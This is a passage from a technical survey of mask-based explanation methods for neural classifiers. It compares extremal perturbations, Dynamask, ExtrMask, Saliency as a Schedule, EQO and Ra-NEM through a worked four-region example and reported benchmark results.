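Max-convolution conflicts slightly with the area constraint, because a smooth edge must pass through values between 0 and 1, so the sorted loss cannot reach zero for a mask that keeps only part of an image. A long, ragged border has more of these intermediate values than a compact one, so a very large lambda somewhat favours compact shapes. The width of the kernel also limits how small or thin a marked region can be. Fong and colleagues describe their optimization as free of tunable hyperparameters, which is fair in comparison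 with the weights it replaces, but the choice of kernel still restricts what an explanation can look like.

That choice matters for thin structures. *SSplain* reports that extremal perturbations broke the blood vessels in its eye scans into disconnected regions, and attributes this to smoothing a mask that starts out rough. The comparison used 400 steps, a quarter as many as Fong and colleagues used, so the shorter search could explain part of the difference.

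*SSplain* enforces its limit more directly. It alternates between improving the mask with gradient steps and projecting a copy of it onto the allowed set, which means keeping the largest values up to the limit and setting the rest to zero. The limit is half of the image's nonzero pixels, so empty pixels don't count towards the total and black backgrounds don't cause the problem they caused for Formby and colleagues' sparsity target. The limit is also a maximum, so the mask may keep less, whereas a mask with an exact area must reach that area even if it has to include regions that lower the score.

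### The threshold and the grid of areas

Fong and colleagues ran most of their demonstrations on ImageNet photographs and VGG16, an image classifier. They searched areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the image. For each area, they took 1,600 gradient steps, starting from a mask that keeps everything. The output was the classifier's score for the correct class before conversion into a probability, and the threshold was the full image's score.

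These settings replace lambda. In the example, any threshold up to .50 selects A, one between .50 and .80 selects BC, one between .80 and .95 selects ABC, and anything higher keeps the whole image. Like DiffMask's limit, a threshold is easier to explain than a penalty per region, but the problem doesn't determine whether 75 or 90 per cent of the score is enough.

Fong and colleagues' threshold would be useless in the example, where only ABCD reaches the full score. It gives fairly well-localised masks on photographs because hiding the surroundings often raises the class score, as it did for the porcupine. The size of the extremal mask therefore depends on how much the blur raises the score as well as on how much evidence the visible region contains. A mask that matches the raw score may still give a lower probability if the scores of other classes have also risen.

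Searching only six areas also introduces error. If the smallest sufficient mask has an area of 21 per cent, the search returns 40 per cent, nearly double. If even the 80 per cent mask is insufficient, the search finds no sufficient mask.

Fong and colleagues used a much finer grid of 21 sizes for the masks over channels, from a single channel to all 528 in one layer of GoogLeNet, another image classifier. In one example, 25 channels were enough to match the original score. Channels have no spatial layout to smooth, so this version needs only the area constraint. They also averaged the extremal masks over all images of a class, which pointed to channels that respond specifically to that class.

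### When "no smaller mask suffices" is true

Fong and colleagues write that any mask with a smaller area than the extremal mask must fall below the threshold, so one mask describes a whole family of perturbations. This follows from the definition of an extremal mask, but that definition assumes that the search finds the true best mask at every area.

Suppose the search for a pair in the example starts from A and adds the region that helps most. It ends at AB or AC, which both score .60, and never tries BC. At a threshold of .75, the method would report ABC and imply that no pair is enough, although BC scores .80.

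We can therefore be more confident that a reported mask suffices than that no smaller mask does. Running the model once on the masked input confirms that the mask suffices, but if the search finds no sufficient mask at a smaller area, it may have missed one. In practice, the extremal area is an upper bound on the smallest sufficient area, for the chosen reference and among masks as smooth as the kernel allows. The search also tests only a grid of areas, so a smaller sufficient area could lie between two grid points.

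Searches seem to miss good masks. *Start Smart* argues that a mask's initial values matter, and notes that mask methods typically start from a uniform mask or from all ones. If every search reached the true optimum, the starting point could affect only how quickly the search got there. *SSplain* starts from the brightness of each pixel, because bright vessels are a plausible first guess.

### Masks found separately need not fit together

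No term in the objective connects the search at one area with the search at the next. In the example, a perfect search would find A, then BC, then ABC as the area grows, so A drops out and then returns, as it did when lambda fell.

Fong and colleagues learned each mask independently, so a larger mask need not contain the smaller ones. They nevertheless write that a growing area reveals more of the image in order of decreasing importance. In their pictures, the 5 per cent masks show details such as a banjo's fretboard or an elephant's tusk, and the larger ones cover more of the object. The score rose consistently with area in 98.45 per cent of ImageNet validation images, but a rising score doesn't show that the masks are nested.

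The lack of an ordering became a practical problem when Fong and colleagues tested their method on the pointing game. In this test, an attribution method produces a map for each object class in an image and scores a hit if the map's highest point falls inside an object of that class. A binary mask has no single highest point, so they computed masks at four areas, summed them and blurred the result. The areas were 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 per cent for PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and 1.8, 2.5, 5 and 10 per cent for COCO, whose objects are smaller.

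The table gives the percentage of hits on 4,952 VOC images and about 50,000 COCO images, with the result for a harder subset in brackets. ResNet-50 is a second classifier, and the "image centre" column shows the result of always pointing at the middle of the image.

| Images and classifier | Image centre | RISE | Grad-CAM | Extremal perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, VGG16 | 69.6 (42.4) | 86.9 (75.1) | 86.6 (74.0) | 88.0 (76.1) |
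| VOC, ResNet-50 | 69.6 (42.4) | 86.4 (78.8) | 90.4 (82.3) | 88.9 (78.7) |
| COCO, VGG16 | 27.8 (19.5) | 50.8 (45.3) | 54.2 (49.0) | 51.5 (45.9) |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 27.8 (19.5) | 54.7 (50.0) | 57.3 (52.3) | 56.5 (51.5) |

Extremal perturbations did best on VOC with VGG16, but Grad-CAM beat them in the other three settings, by 0.8 to 2.7 points on the full sets. Fong and Vedaldi's penalized masks were not competitive on this test. The summed masks usually peaked on the right object, but the test provides little evidence about the extremal mask itself, because it used no threshold and never selected a smallest sufficient area. The choice of areas also relied on knowledge of typical object sizes in each dataset.

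Adding the masks produces a ranking but can lose information that the separate masks contain. In the example, the best masks of sizes one, two and three are A, BC and ABC. A, B and C each appear in two of them, so they tie in the sum, which no longer shows that A is the strongest single region.

### Dynamask and later work on time series

*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) extends the area constraint to models that take several measurements over time as input, such as a patient's vital signs. Each region is one measurement at one moment. The method, Dynamask, replaces a hidden value with a blur over time or an average of nearby values, and can also penalize jumps between consecutive mask values. It measures error as the change from the original prediction, so the extremal mask is the smallest one whose error stays below a limit.

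Dynamask uses the same sorted loss but gradually increases its weight, typically from 0.1 to 100 over 1,000 steps. At first the prediction error dominates and raises the mask values of useful inputs. Later the sorted loss dominates and pushes all the mask values towards 0 or 1.

Crabbé and van der Schaar chose the area differently in each of their three experiments:

| Experiment | Areas searched | Rule for choosing |
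|---|---|---|
| Artificial model with known important inputs | 50 areas, from 0.1% to 5% | lowest error |
| Network trained on artificial data | 11 areas, from 15% to 35% | smallest area with an error below a limit |
| Hospital deaths predicted from 48 hours of records | 10% | fixed in advance |

In the first experiment, exactly 5 per cent of the inputs mattered, and 5 per cent was also the largest mask area in the grid. Crabbé and van der Schaar stopped there because the error levelled off at about that point. Dynamask found far more of the important inputs than its rivals. Its recall, averaged over cut-offs for calling an input important, was .58 and .68 in two versions of the task, while no other method exceeded .16. But the grid's upper limit also prevented Dynamask from selecting many more inputs than mattered.

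The same applies to the second experiment, where one third of the inputs mattered. Dynamask marked 32 per cent of the inputs as important, but it could hardly have marked many more, because the grid had no area above 35 per cent. Crabbé and van der Schaar compare this with 87 per cent for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference to the input, and take it as evidence that Dynamask selects no more than it needs.

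The error limit in that experiment is also puzzling, because by the printed formula no mask could get below it. Crabbé and van der Schaar set the limit at 0.9 times the error of a mask that keeps everything. They measure error as the cross-entropy between the original and new predictions, which is lowest when the prediction doesn't change. A mask that keeps everything leaves the prediction unchanged, so it already has the lowest possible error. The code must either measure the error differently or fall back on another rule.

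Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, dropped the area constraint, arguing that it was unclear how to choose the area for complex data and that tuning it meant training many masks. Enguehard's method, ExtrMask, returns to penalizing the sum of the mask values and also trains a small network to produce the reference. On the same kind of artificial data as Crabbé and van der Schaar's second experiment, average precision (the share of marked inputs that matter) rose from .711 with Dynamask to .885 with ExtrMask, and recall rose from .763 to .781. Crabbé and van der Schaar had reported a precision of .88 for Dynamask, and Enguehard attributes such differences to problems in their original code.

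ExtrMask also changed the reference, so this comparison doesn't show that a penalty is better than a stated area. On the hospital data, a version that replaced hidden values with zero, the average over all patients, already beat Dynamask. The penalty also still needed tuning. On the artificial data, a weight of 1 gave a precision of .89 and a recall of .75. At 0.1, precision fell to .63, and at 10, precision fell to .30 and recall to .16. Enguehard could see that 1 was a good value because the correct answers were known for this data.

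Most later methods do not fix the area in advance. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) penalizes the expected number of nonzero mask values, much as DiffMask does for text, and the user sets the weight of the penalty. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) trains a network to output the probability of keeping each input. The way sparsity is set may matter little for some purposes. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) applied Dynamask and ExtrMask to two patients, and both methods gave higher scores to measurements close to the onset of the event.

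### Training a network to stay within area bounds

*What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) uses the sorted loss to train a network, called an explainer, that outputs one mask for every class in a single pass. The explainer is trained so that the frozen classifier recognises the right classes from what the masks keep and is as uncertain as possible about what they hide.

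No single area suits every object, so Stalder and colleagues replace the fixed area with a lower bound $a$ and an upper bound $b$. They sort each mask's values from highest to lowest, then penalize the mask as too small if any value in the top share $a$ is below 1, and as too large if any value beyond the top share $b$ is above 0. Neither penalty applies to the values ranked between the two bounds.

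With bounds of 25 and 75 per cent in the four-region example, A, BC and ABC would all incur no penalty, so the bounds alone don't determine which mask is selected. Stalder and colleagues add a penalty on the average mask value, which favours the smaller masks, and a weight on the area terms as a whole. The mask's size within the permitted range therefore again depends on how heavily area is penalised. The bounds are also only part of a training loss, and there is no later search to confirm that the mask for a particular image is the smallest that suffices.

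The resulting masks separate classes well. On images containing dogs, VGG16 gave "dog" an average probability of 58.0 per cent for the full image, 57.6 per cent with the dog mask applied and 5.9 per cent with the cat mask applied. Stalder and colleagues also compared the masks with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. On VOC with VGG16, their masks classified 74.6 per cent of pixels correctly as object or background, against 63.9 per cent for extremal perturbations. On COCO with ResNet-50, the two methods scored 65.3 and 56.9 per cent, both below the 70.4 per cent that an empty mask would have scored.

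Object outlines are a poor test of a smallest sufficient mask, because such a mask should leave out most of an animal if the face alone is enough to classify it. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that an attribution should cover only the parts the classifier uses, and that their own method also aims to include less important regions.

Training the explainer on many images creates a further risk. The explainer learns from the correct labels, and in rare cases its strongest mask was for a class that the classifier did not rate highest. Stalder and colleagues suggest that the explainer may have learned to detect those objects better than the classifier. Such a mask could have a reasonable area and still highlight an object that the classifier had missed.

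## Optimising a nested series of masks for one input

Methods that use a penalty or a fixed area search for each mask separately, so a region in a small mask can be missing from a larger one. In *Saliency As A Schedule* (2024), Singh and Namboodiri instead search for an order in which to reveal the whole image. The resulting masks are nested, meaning that each one contains all the smaller ones.

One reason they give for nesting is that a region that matters by itself should still matter when other parts of the image are visible. They call this an inductive bias, meaning an assumption built into the method, and they don't test it. The four-region example violates it. A is the best single region and BC is the best pair, but no nested series contains both. The best nested series reveals A first, then B or C, and totals .50 + .60 + .95 + 1.00 = 3.05 over the four sizes. Choosing the best mask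 for each size separately gives a total of 3.25.

Their other reason for optimising a series is that it removes the advantage of keeping the whole image. In a search for a single mask, the whole image is a good solution, so earlier methods had to penalise the mask's area or fix it. In the example, all 24 possible orders end with the whole image, ABCD, which scores 1.00, so none gains an advantage from it. Only the order of the regions can change the total. The first region is visible in all four masks and the last in only one, so revealing useful regions early raises the total.

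If each region added a fixed amount to the score regardless of which other regions were visible, the best order would add regions from the largest contribution to the smallest. Møller and colleagues prove more generally that if the best masks of all sizes are nested, the order with the largest area under the insertion curve gives the best mask at every size.

### One score map and twenty thresholds

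Saliency as a Schedule, or SaS, starts from an array with one number per pixel, which can take any value. A Gaussian filter smooths the array, and a pooling step then sharpens the transitions by taking a weighted average that favours the highest values nearby. Fong and colleagues used a similar operation to keep smooth masks close to binary. The result is a score map $s$, from which the method makes 20 masks:

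$$m_k = \sigma(s - t_k), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A pixel whose score is far above the threshold $t_k$ gets a mask value near 1, and a pixel whose score is far below it gets a value near 0. All pixels in a mask share the same threshold. The method chooses the thresholds so that the 20 masks have areas of 5, 10, 15 per cent and so on up to 100. No simple formula gives these thresholds, so a numerical solver finds them. For the 5 per cent mask, the solver starts from the score that only 5 per cent of the pixels exceed.

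Suppose that in the four-region example the score map has reached 8 for A, 4 for B, 0 for C and −4 for D. Three of the resulting masks are:

| Stated area | Threshold | A | B | C | D | Average mask value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.9 | .96 | .29 | .01 | .00 | .31 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.00 | .96 | .29 | .01 | .56 |
| 75% | −3.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .96 | .29 | .81 |

No value falls from one row to the next, because lowering the threshold raises $s - t_k$ by the same amount for every region and the sigmoid is increasing. A region can therefore only become more visible as the area grows, which is what nesting means for soft masks. The order of the regions by mask value is also the same in every mask. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, use the same shared-threshold sigmoid to rank the internal components of language models, and note that each mask value rises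 with the budget.

This guarantee holds for any score map, including a random one, so getting nested masks from SaS is not evidence that a network's best masks are nested.

The average mask values in the table exceed the stated areas because Singh and Namboodiri measure area as the average of the squared mask values. This makes no difference for a binary mask, but a mask of .5 everywhere has an area of only 25 per cent by this measure. At the 5 per cent level, a flat score map would give a mask of about .22 everywhere. The measure thus allows grey masks a higher average value than binary masks of the same stated area, though the search can make the masks sharper by moving the scores further apart.

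### A loss without an area term

At each step, SaS blurs the image according to each of the 20 masks and runs the classifier on the results. Singh and Namboodiri define an insertion loss and a deletion loss:

$$L_I = -\sum_k f(x_{m_k}), \qquad L_D = \sum_k f(x_{1-m_k}) .$$

Here $f$ is the class score before conversion into a probability. The method can minimise either loss or their sum. Minimising the insertion loss is equivalent to maximising the area under a 20-point insertion curve, except that the masks are soft. A gradient step then adjusts the array underlying the score map, and the solver finds new thresholds.

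The new thresholds make an area penalty unnecessary. If a step raised every score by 1, every threshold would also rise by 1 and the masks would stay the same, so the search can improve the masks only by changing the scores relative to one another.

Each mask mainly affects the regions close to its threshold. A small change in a region's score changes its mask value $m$ in proportion to $m(1-m)$, which is .25 when $m$ is .5 and almost zero when $m$ is near 0 or 1. In the 25 per cent mask above, this factor is .21 for B, .04 for A and less than .01 for C and D, so that mask mostly determines whether B should rank higher. The 50 per cent mask does the same for C, and the 75 per cent mask for D. A single mask would give little guidance about regions far from its threshold.

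Singh and Namboodiri tracked how the class score for one image varied with the visible area as the search progressed. The score stayed fixed at the ends of the curve, where the image is fully hidden or fully visible, while the middle rose into a hump. The small masks came to contain the regions relevant to the class, so the larger masks could add only irrelevant regions, which lowered the score. Any order of revealing the image must eventually include the irrelevant regions, and a good order reveals them last.

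SaS has no lambda, but it still requires choosing how much each mask size should count. The loss weights all 20 masks equally. The last mask hardly depends on the order because it keeps the whole image, and 15 of the other 19 keep more than a fifth of it. A gain of .03 in each of those 15 masks adds .45 to the total, which outweighs a loss of .40 in the 5 per cent mask. An order can therefore have a good total even if its smallest mask is poor.

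The final output is the score map, rescaled from 0 to 1. Rescaling preserves the order, but the values no longer correspond to any particular mask. A reader who wants a single region must still choose a cutoff, such as the smallest area whose score reaches a stated threshold.

### How the series differs from the masks in I-GOS

I-GOS, the penalized method from Qi and colleagues, also runs the classifier on a series of about 20 masks at each step. Its masks are scaled copies of the current mask $m$:

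$$\tfrac{1}{20}m,\ \tfrac{2}{20}m,\ \ldots,\ m .$$

Halving the 50 per cent mask in the table fades all the regions at the same rate. This gives .50 for A, .48 for B, .15 for C and almost zero for D, so the classifier receives A and B about equally blurred. The 25 per cent mask from the shared threshold has a similar average value but keeps A almost fully visible and hides most of B, which allows the search to determine whether A or B should come first.

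Scaled copies are also nested in that no mask value falls as the fraction grows. But the series ends at $m$, so I-GOS never evaluates a mask that keeps more than $m$ does. Singh and Namboodiri consider this path incomplete and object that the intermediate images look blurred all over. I-GOS, however, uses the copies only to improve its search for one penalized mask.

### Results on small images

Singh and Namboodiri tested SaS on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of photographs in 10 and 100 classes. All the images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the classifiers were ResNet8 and VGG16. The search minimised the insertion and deletion losses together for 200 steps per image.

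The evaluation used 11 binary masks, from 0 to 100 per cent of the image, and filled hidden pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours. SaS had used blur during the search, so the test also shows whether its rankings hold up under a different reference. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, with the best result for each classifier in bold. "Gradient" ranks pixels by how strongly the class score responds to a small change in each one, and guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. (The original table misprints four of these values, which are recalculated here from its insertion and deletion scores.)

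| Images and classifier | SaS | Guided backpropagation | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet8 | .463 | **.476** | .391 | .264 | .258 |
| MNIST, VGG16 | **.549** | .530 | .542 | .386 | −.025 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet8 | **.443** | .365 | .181 | .231 | .284 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | **.615** | .469 | .343 | .370 | −.019 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet8 | **.490** | .350 | .214 | .177 | .276 |
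| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | **.526** | .391 | .257 | .270 | .012 |

SaS had the best combined scores on both sets of photographs, beating the next best method by .078 to .146. It also had the best insertion and deletion scores in all four of those settings. On MNIST, it had the best deletion scores, but integrated gradients had higher insertion scores, .738 against .663 with ResNet8 and .899 against .808 with VGG16. The deletion scores for integrated gradients were much worse, .474 and .512 against .201 and .259, so its combined scores were low.

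Singh and Namboodiri leave the MNIST result for further study. One possible explanation for it is that smoothing makes it hard for a mask to follow the thin strokes of a digit, while a method that scores each pixel separately does not have this limit. The small lead with VGG16 on MNIST, .549 against .542, is weak evidence because the results have no confidence intervals.

SaS had an advantage in this test because it minimised a loss that closely resembles the combined score, separately for each image. None of the other methods in the table optimises insertion or deletion. The results show that direct optimisation finds orders that score well, even after a change of reference, but they don't show that nesting is responsible.

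Singh and Namboodiri compare SaS with methods that optimise a single mask, such as extremal perturbations and iGOS++, only by eye and not numerically, using ImageNet photographs and VGG16. They describe the extremal masks as fixed on a single region, the iGOS++ maps as very sparse and their own maps as more detailed. More detail is not necessarily better, since an extremal mask is meant to leave out whatever the classifier does not need.

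The series has a more distinctive use inside the network. To find which parts of an image influence a layer $l$, Singh and Namboodiri replace the class score with the difference between the layer's activations on the original and masked images:

$$L_l = \sum_k \| f^l(x) - f^l(x_{m_k}) \|^2 .$$

A single mask could bring this difference to zero by keeping the whole image, whereas a series of masks does best by first revealing the regions that restore the activations soonest. Singh and Namboodiri applied this to the three fully connected layers at the end of VGG16. The earlier layers depended on the trees as well as the snake in one picture, and on both the dog and the cat in another. In layers closer to the class score, the maps concentrated on the snake and the dog. Both pictures were hand-picked, but a single-mask search would have needed a rule for the mask's area to produce either map.

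### Growing the mask one level at a time

Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO) builds a nested series of masks without a shared score map. Zhang and McMillan designed it to optimise the insertion curve directly, as part of a study of whether high insertion scores indicate faithful explanations. It produces five soft masks for the network's top-ranked class, keeping 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the image.

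The search starts with the 10 per cent mask and spends 100 gradient steps on it. It then builds the 30 per cent mask by adding to the finished one, and continues in the same way up to 90 per cent. Each mask is the previous one plus an increment that cannot be negative:

$$m_{30} = m_{10} + \delta_{30}, \qquad \delta_{30} \ge 0 .$$

If a gradient step would lower a pixel below its value in the previous mask, the method resets it to that value. It also caps every value at 1. These two rules guarantee nesting but, unlike a shared threshold, they don't keep the pixels in the same order at every level.

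Adding an increment doesn't by itself produce a mask of the right size, so EQO keeps an area penalty at each level. For an image with $d$ pixels and a target area $a$, the objective is

$$\max_{m_a} \; f(x_{m_a}) - \beta \left| \sum_i m_{a,i} - a d \right| .$$

The weight $\beta$ is .1 by default, so each extra pixel adds a penalty of .1, in units of the raw class score. On a 224 by 224 image, exceeding the target by one percentage point would add a penalty of about 50, far more than the extra pixels are likely to add to the score. Like the lambda in Fong and colleagues' area constraint, $\beta$ only enforces a chosen size. But the penalty depends on the sum of the mask values, so unlike their sorted loss, it allows a uniform grey mask.

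EQO averages the five masks into one map. If the masks were binary, a pixel in the 10 per cent mask would appear in all five and get 1, one that entered at 30 per cent would get .8, and one that never entered would get 0. Because the masks are nested, each could then be recovered from the average. In the four-region example, averaging A, AB and ABC gives 1 for A, .67 for B and .33 for C, whereas the separately chosen masks left all three tied.

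Soft masks can lose some of this information. Suppose one pixel has a value of .5 in all five masks, and another is hidden in the first two and fully visible in the other three. The averages are .5 and .6, so the second pixel ranks higher even though the smallest mask hides it completely. This cannot happen in SaS, where one score map sets the order for every size.

### Joint search and early commitments

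All the masks in SaS adjust the same score map at every step, so the search can still move a region down the order if the larger masks do better without it. EQO cannot do this because once it has finished the 10 per cent mask, every later mask has to contain that mask.

The two approaches give the same result on the original four-region example. Adding the best region at each size gives A, then AB or AC, then ABC, which is also the nested series with the highest total. They give different results if A alone scores .35 instead of .50 and all other scores stay the same. The table leaves out the whole image, which adds 1.00 to the total for every order.

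| Order | One region | Two regions | Three regions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | .35 | .60 | .95 | 1.90 |
| B, A, C | .20 | .60 | .95 | 1.75 |
| B, C, A | .20 | .80 | .95 | **1.95** |

Growth by levels still starts with A, the best single region, so it never reaches the pair BC. The order B, C, A does better on the joint objective because its gain of .20 at two regions is larger than its loss of .15 at one.

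A joint search may still fail to find that order. A search that starts from A, B, C and swaps neighbouring regions would have to pass through B, A, C, where the total drops to 1.75. Gradient descent changes the scores in small steps, so it could get stuck in the same way.

It is also debatable whether B, C, A is the better explanation. Someone who looks only at the smallest mask would see B, which scores .20, even though A scores .35. With growth by levels, the larger masks have no influence on the smallest, so any loss in score occurs at the larger sizes. That seems preferable for showing a compact region, but less so for ranking the whole image.

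Adding scores across sizes makes the scale of the output matter again, as it did with a penalty. The sum weighs a gain at one size against a loss at another, and taking the logarithm of the scores changes that balance. On the logarithmic scale, A, B, C beats B, C, A, because .35 × .60 is .21 and .20 × .80 is only .16. The joint objective therefore gives a different order than it does on the original scale, even with the same classifier and masks. Growth by levels would start with A on either scale.

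The published scores don't show which approach works better on real images, because Singh and Namboodiri tested SaS on MNIST and CIFAR, while Zhang and McMillan used ImageNet and a set of bird photographs. If masks are grown level by level and the 10 per cent mask settles on a pattern that exploits a quirk of the network, all five masks will contain that pattern, and the averaged map will rank it as the most important part of the image. A joint search can revise such a pattern until the last step, but it tends to keep the pattern if it also raises the score at the larger sizes.

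## Learning one ordering by training on random mask sizes

Saliency as a Schedule runs the classifier on 20 masks at every step of its search. Training can instead draw one or a few mask sizes at random at each step and cover all the sizes over many steps. Møller and colleagues use random sizes to train a network that ranks the pixels of a new image in a single pass. Arora and colleagues use them to rank the internal components of language models. Neither method has a sparsity penalty or a fixed area, but both need a budget distribution, which sets how often training draws each size.

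Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a budget $k$.
2. Keep the $k$ regions with the highest scores and put the reference in place of the others.
3. Run the model on the result.
4. Adjust the scores in the direction that raises the output.

If every size from 1 to $d$ is equally likely, the expected output for a given ordering is

$$\mathbb{E}_k[f(S_k)] = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{1}{d}\, f(S_k) = \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{ins}} .$$

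A single random mask therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the area under the insertion curve. In the four-region example, the order A, B, C, D scores .50, .60, .95 and 1.00 at its four sizes. Each draw gives one of these scores with equal probability, and their average, .7625, is the area under the curve. The order B, C, A, D averages .7375, so averaging over enough draws would favour putting A first.

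But a single draw is very noisy. Møller and colleagues derive a bound showing that it takes about 185 draws to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent probability when outputs lie between 0 and 1. Their method draws six per image, which is too few to measure the area for one image, but the errors tend to cancel over thousands of training steps.

### Getting a gradient through the choice of regions

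The second step is a problem for gradient methods because a small change in a region's score usually leaves the top $k$ regions the same, so the output doesn't change and the gradient is zero. When two scores cross at the cut-off, one region suddenly replaces another. *Fast, Differentiable and Sparse Top-k* (Sander, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2023) replaces this discontinuous operation with a smooth one that still sets most values to exactly zero.

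Arora and colleagues use a simpler operator, sigmoid top-k, from Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour (2025), in *Differentiable Top-k*. It turns the scores $s_i$ into a soft mask:

$$m_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i m_i = k .$$

This mask is nearly the same as the one in Saliency as a Schedule, but the budget limits the sum of the mask values instead of the sum of their squares. A numerical search again finds $c_k$. *VisionSelector* (2025), which uses the same operator to choose image tokens for a multimodal language model, finds it by halving an interval 64 times.

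With the earlier scores of 8, 4, 0 and −4 for A, B, C and D and a budget of two, $c_k$ is −2 and the mask values are 1.00, .88, .12 and .00. For each unit that B's score rises, at the initial slope, B's mask value rises by .054 and C's falls by .051, while A's and D's barely change. The values must still add up to two, so no region can gain unless others lose. In general, the gradient for a score is

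$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i} = w_i\,(g_i - \bar g), \qquad w_i = m_i(1-m_i),$$

where $g_i$ is the effect on the output of making region $i$ slightly more visible, and $\bar g$ is the average of these effects weighted by $w_i$. A region moves up the ordering if revealing it helps more than revealing the other regions near the cut-off.

### Ra-NEM: predicting the ordering with a network

Møller and colleagues' method, Ra-NEM (Ranking Neural Explanation Mask), attaches a masking network to a frozen classifier. The masking network receives the classifier's intermediate representations, but not the image itself, and outputs a score for each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The training images don't need labels, because the masking network is trained to preserve the probability of whichever class the classifier ranks first on the full image.

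For each budget, Ra-NEM adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the scores and keeps the $k$ highest. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) uses this procedure, called the Gumbel-top-k trick, to sample sequences. It is equivalent to drawing $k$ pixels one after another without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their scores. If pixel A's score exceeds pixel B's by 0.69, A ranks above B twice as often as below it, and if the difference is 3, about 20 times as often. With the noise, pixels just below the cut-off can sometimes enter the mask, but the noise has less effect as the scores spread out. Ra-NEM needs only one sort, whereas an earlier method made a separate random choice for each of the $k$ features, which takes too much computation when a mask may keep tens of thousands of pixels.

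The classifier then receives a binary mask, but the gradient calculation uses the slopes of a soft mask, a method called a straight-through estimator. Suppose the scores after adding noise are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the budget is two. The classifier receives the mask 1, 1, 0, 0. For the gradient, Ra-NEM uses a sigmoid centred on the highest hidden score, which gives .88, .73, .50 and .27. The gradient is only approximate, because it combines the classifier's response to one mask with the slopes of another. But no pixel is half visible, so the network cannot satisfy a budget with a uniform grey mask. Binary masks also suit inputs such as words, where partial hiding has no clear meaning, although Møller and colleagues tested only images.

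Hidden pixels receive one of three references, drawn at random: a blur, zeros, or noise with the same mean and variance as the input. The loss is the negative probability of the class and contains no other terms.

Møller and colleagues give two descriptions of how Ra-NEM draws six mask sizes for each image. In the main text, it draws them independently. In the list of settings, it divides the possible sizes into six equal ranges and draws one from each. Both schemes weight all sizes equally on average, but the second is less noisy because every image gets both small and large masks. Very small masks are still rare under either scheme, and an image has at most a 30 per cent chance of getting a mask that keeps less than 5 per cent of its pixels.

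Training also covers only the insertion half of the usual insertion and deletion test. The usual deletion curve, from Petsiuk and colleagues, hides the highest-ranked regions first, so it depends on masks that Ra-NEM is not trained on. Møller and colleagues write that the insertion and deletion areas are equivalent when both curves use the same reference, which is true of the formula they print, where the deletion curve hides the lowest-ranked regions first. In the four-region example, the order A, B, C, D has the best insertion total, 3.05. Hiding the regions in that order leaves scores of .82, .22, .05 and 0, for a deletion total of 1.09. The order B, A, C, D has a worse insertion total, 2.75, but a better deletion total, .89, since lower is better for deletion.

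### Ra-NEM on four image classifiers

Møller and colleagues trained a masking network on 10,000 images for each of four ImageNet classifiers and tested it on 1,000 other images. The classifiers were three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and VGG16) and a vision transformer. The table compares Ra-NEM with methods that don't learn a mask through a second network or under an area constraint. Each score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, using blur for insertion and zeros for deletion. The best score in each row is in bold.

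| Classifier | Ra-NEM | RISE | Schulz and colleagues | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | **.607** | .568 | .531 | .484 | .397 | .396 |
| ConvNeXt | **.468** | .253 | .311 | .321 | .332 | .158 |
| VGG16 | .395 | **.532** | .522 | .502 | .313 | .296 |
| Vision transformer | **.506** | .336 | not tested | .254 | .456 | .325 |

(Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM, and the column for Schulz and colleagues refers to the version of their method that optimises a mask for each image.)

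Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers, but only its lead on ConvNeXt is both large and clearly significant. Møller and colleagues report highly significant differences for most pairs of methods, but their claim excludes RISE on ResNet-50 and Integrated Gradients on the vision transformer, the methods closest to Ra-NEM in the table for those two classifiers.

On VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth of the nine methods tested, .137 behind RISE and also behind extremal perturbations. Møller and colleagues suggest that smooth maps may suit VGG16. They also suggest that Ra-NEM can focus on the wrong area because it predicts an ordering for a new image without checking it against the classifier's output. The lack of a check can explain why Ra-NEM sometimes loses, but not why it lost so clearly only on VGG16.

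The strongest evidence for Ra-NEM is its consistency across classifiers. Every other method in the table did much worse on some classifiers than on others. RISE, for example, scored .568 on ResNet-50 but .253 on ConvNeXt, while Ra-NEM never scored below .395.

Like Saliency as a Schedule, Ra-NEM has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on something close to the test score. Its results are still more informative in one respect. Its training did not use the test images, so a good score means that the network learned something that carries over to new images and did not just fit each image separately.

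Training and testing also shared two references, blur and zeros, but this seems to have mattered little. A version for ConvNeXt trained only with noise scored .465, compared with .468 for one trained with all three references. The number of budgets per image mattered more. On ResNet-50, the score rose from .520 with one budget to .560 with two, .596 with four, .607 with six and .617 with eight.

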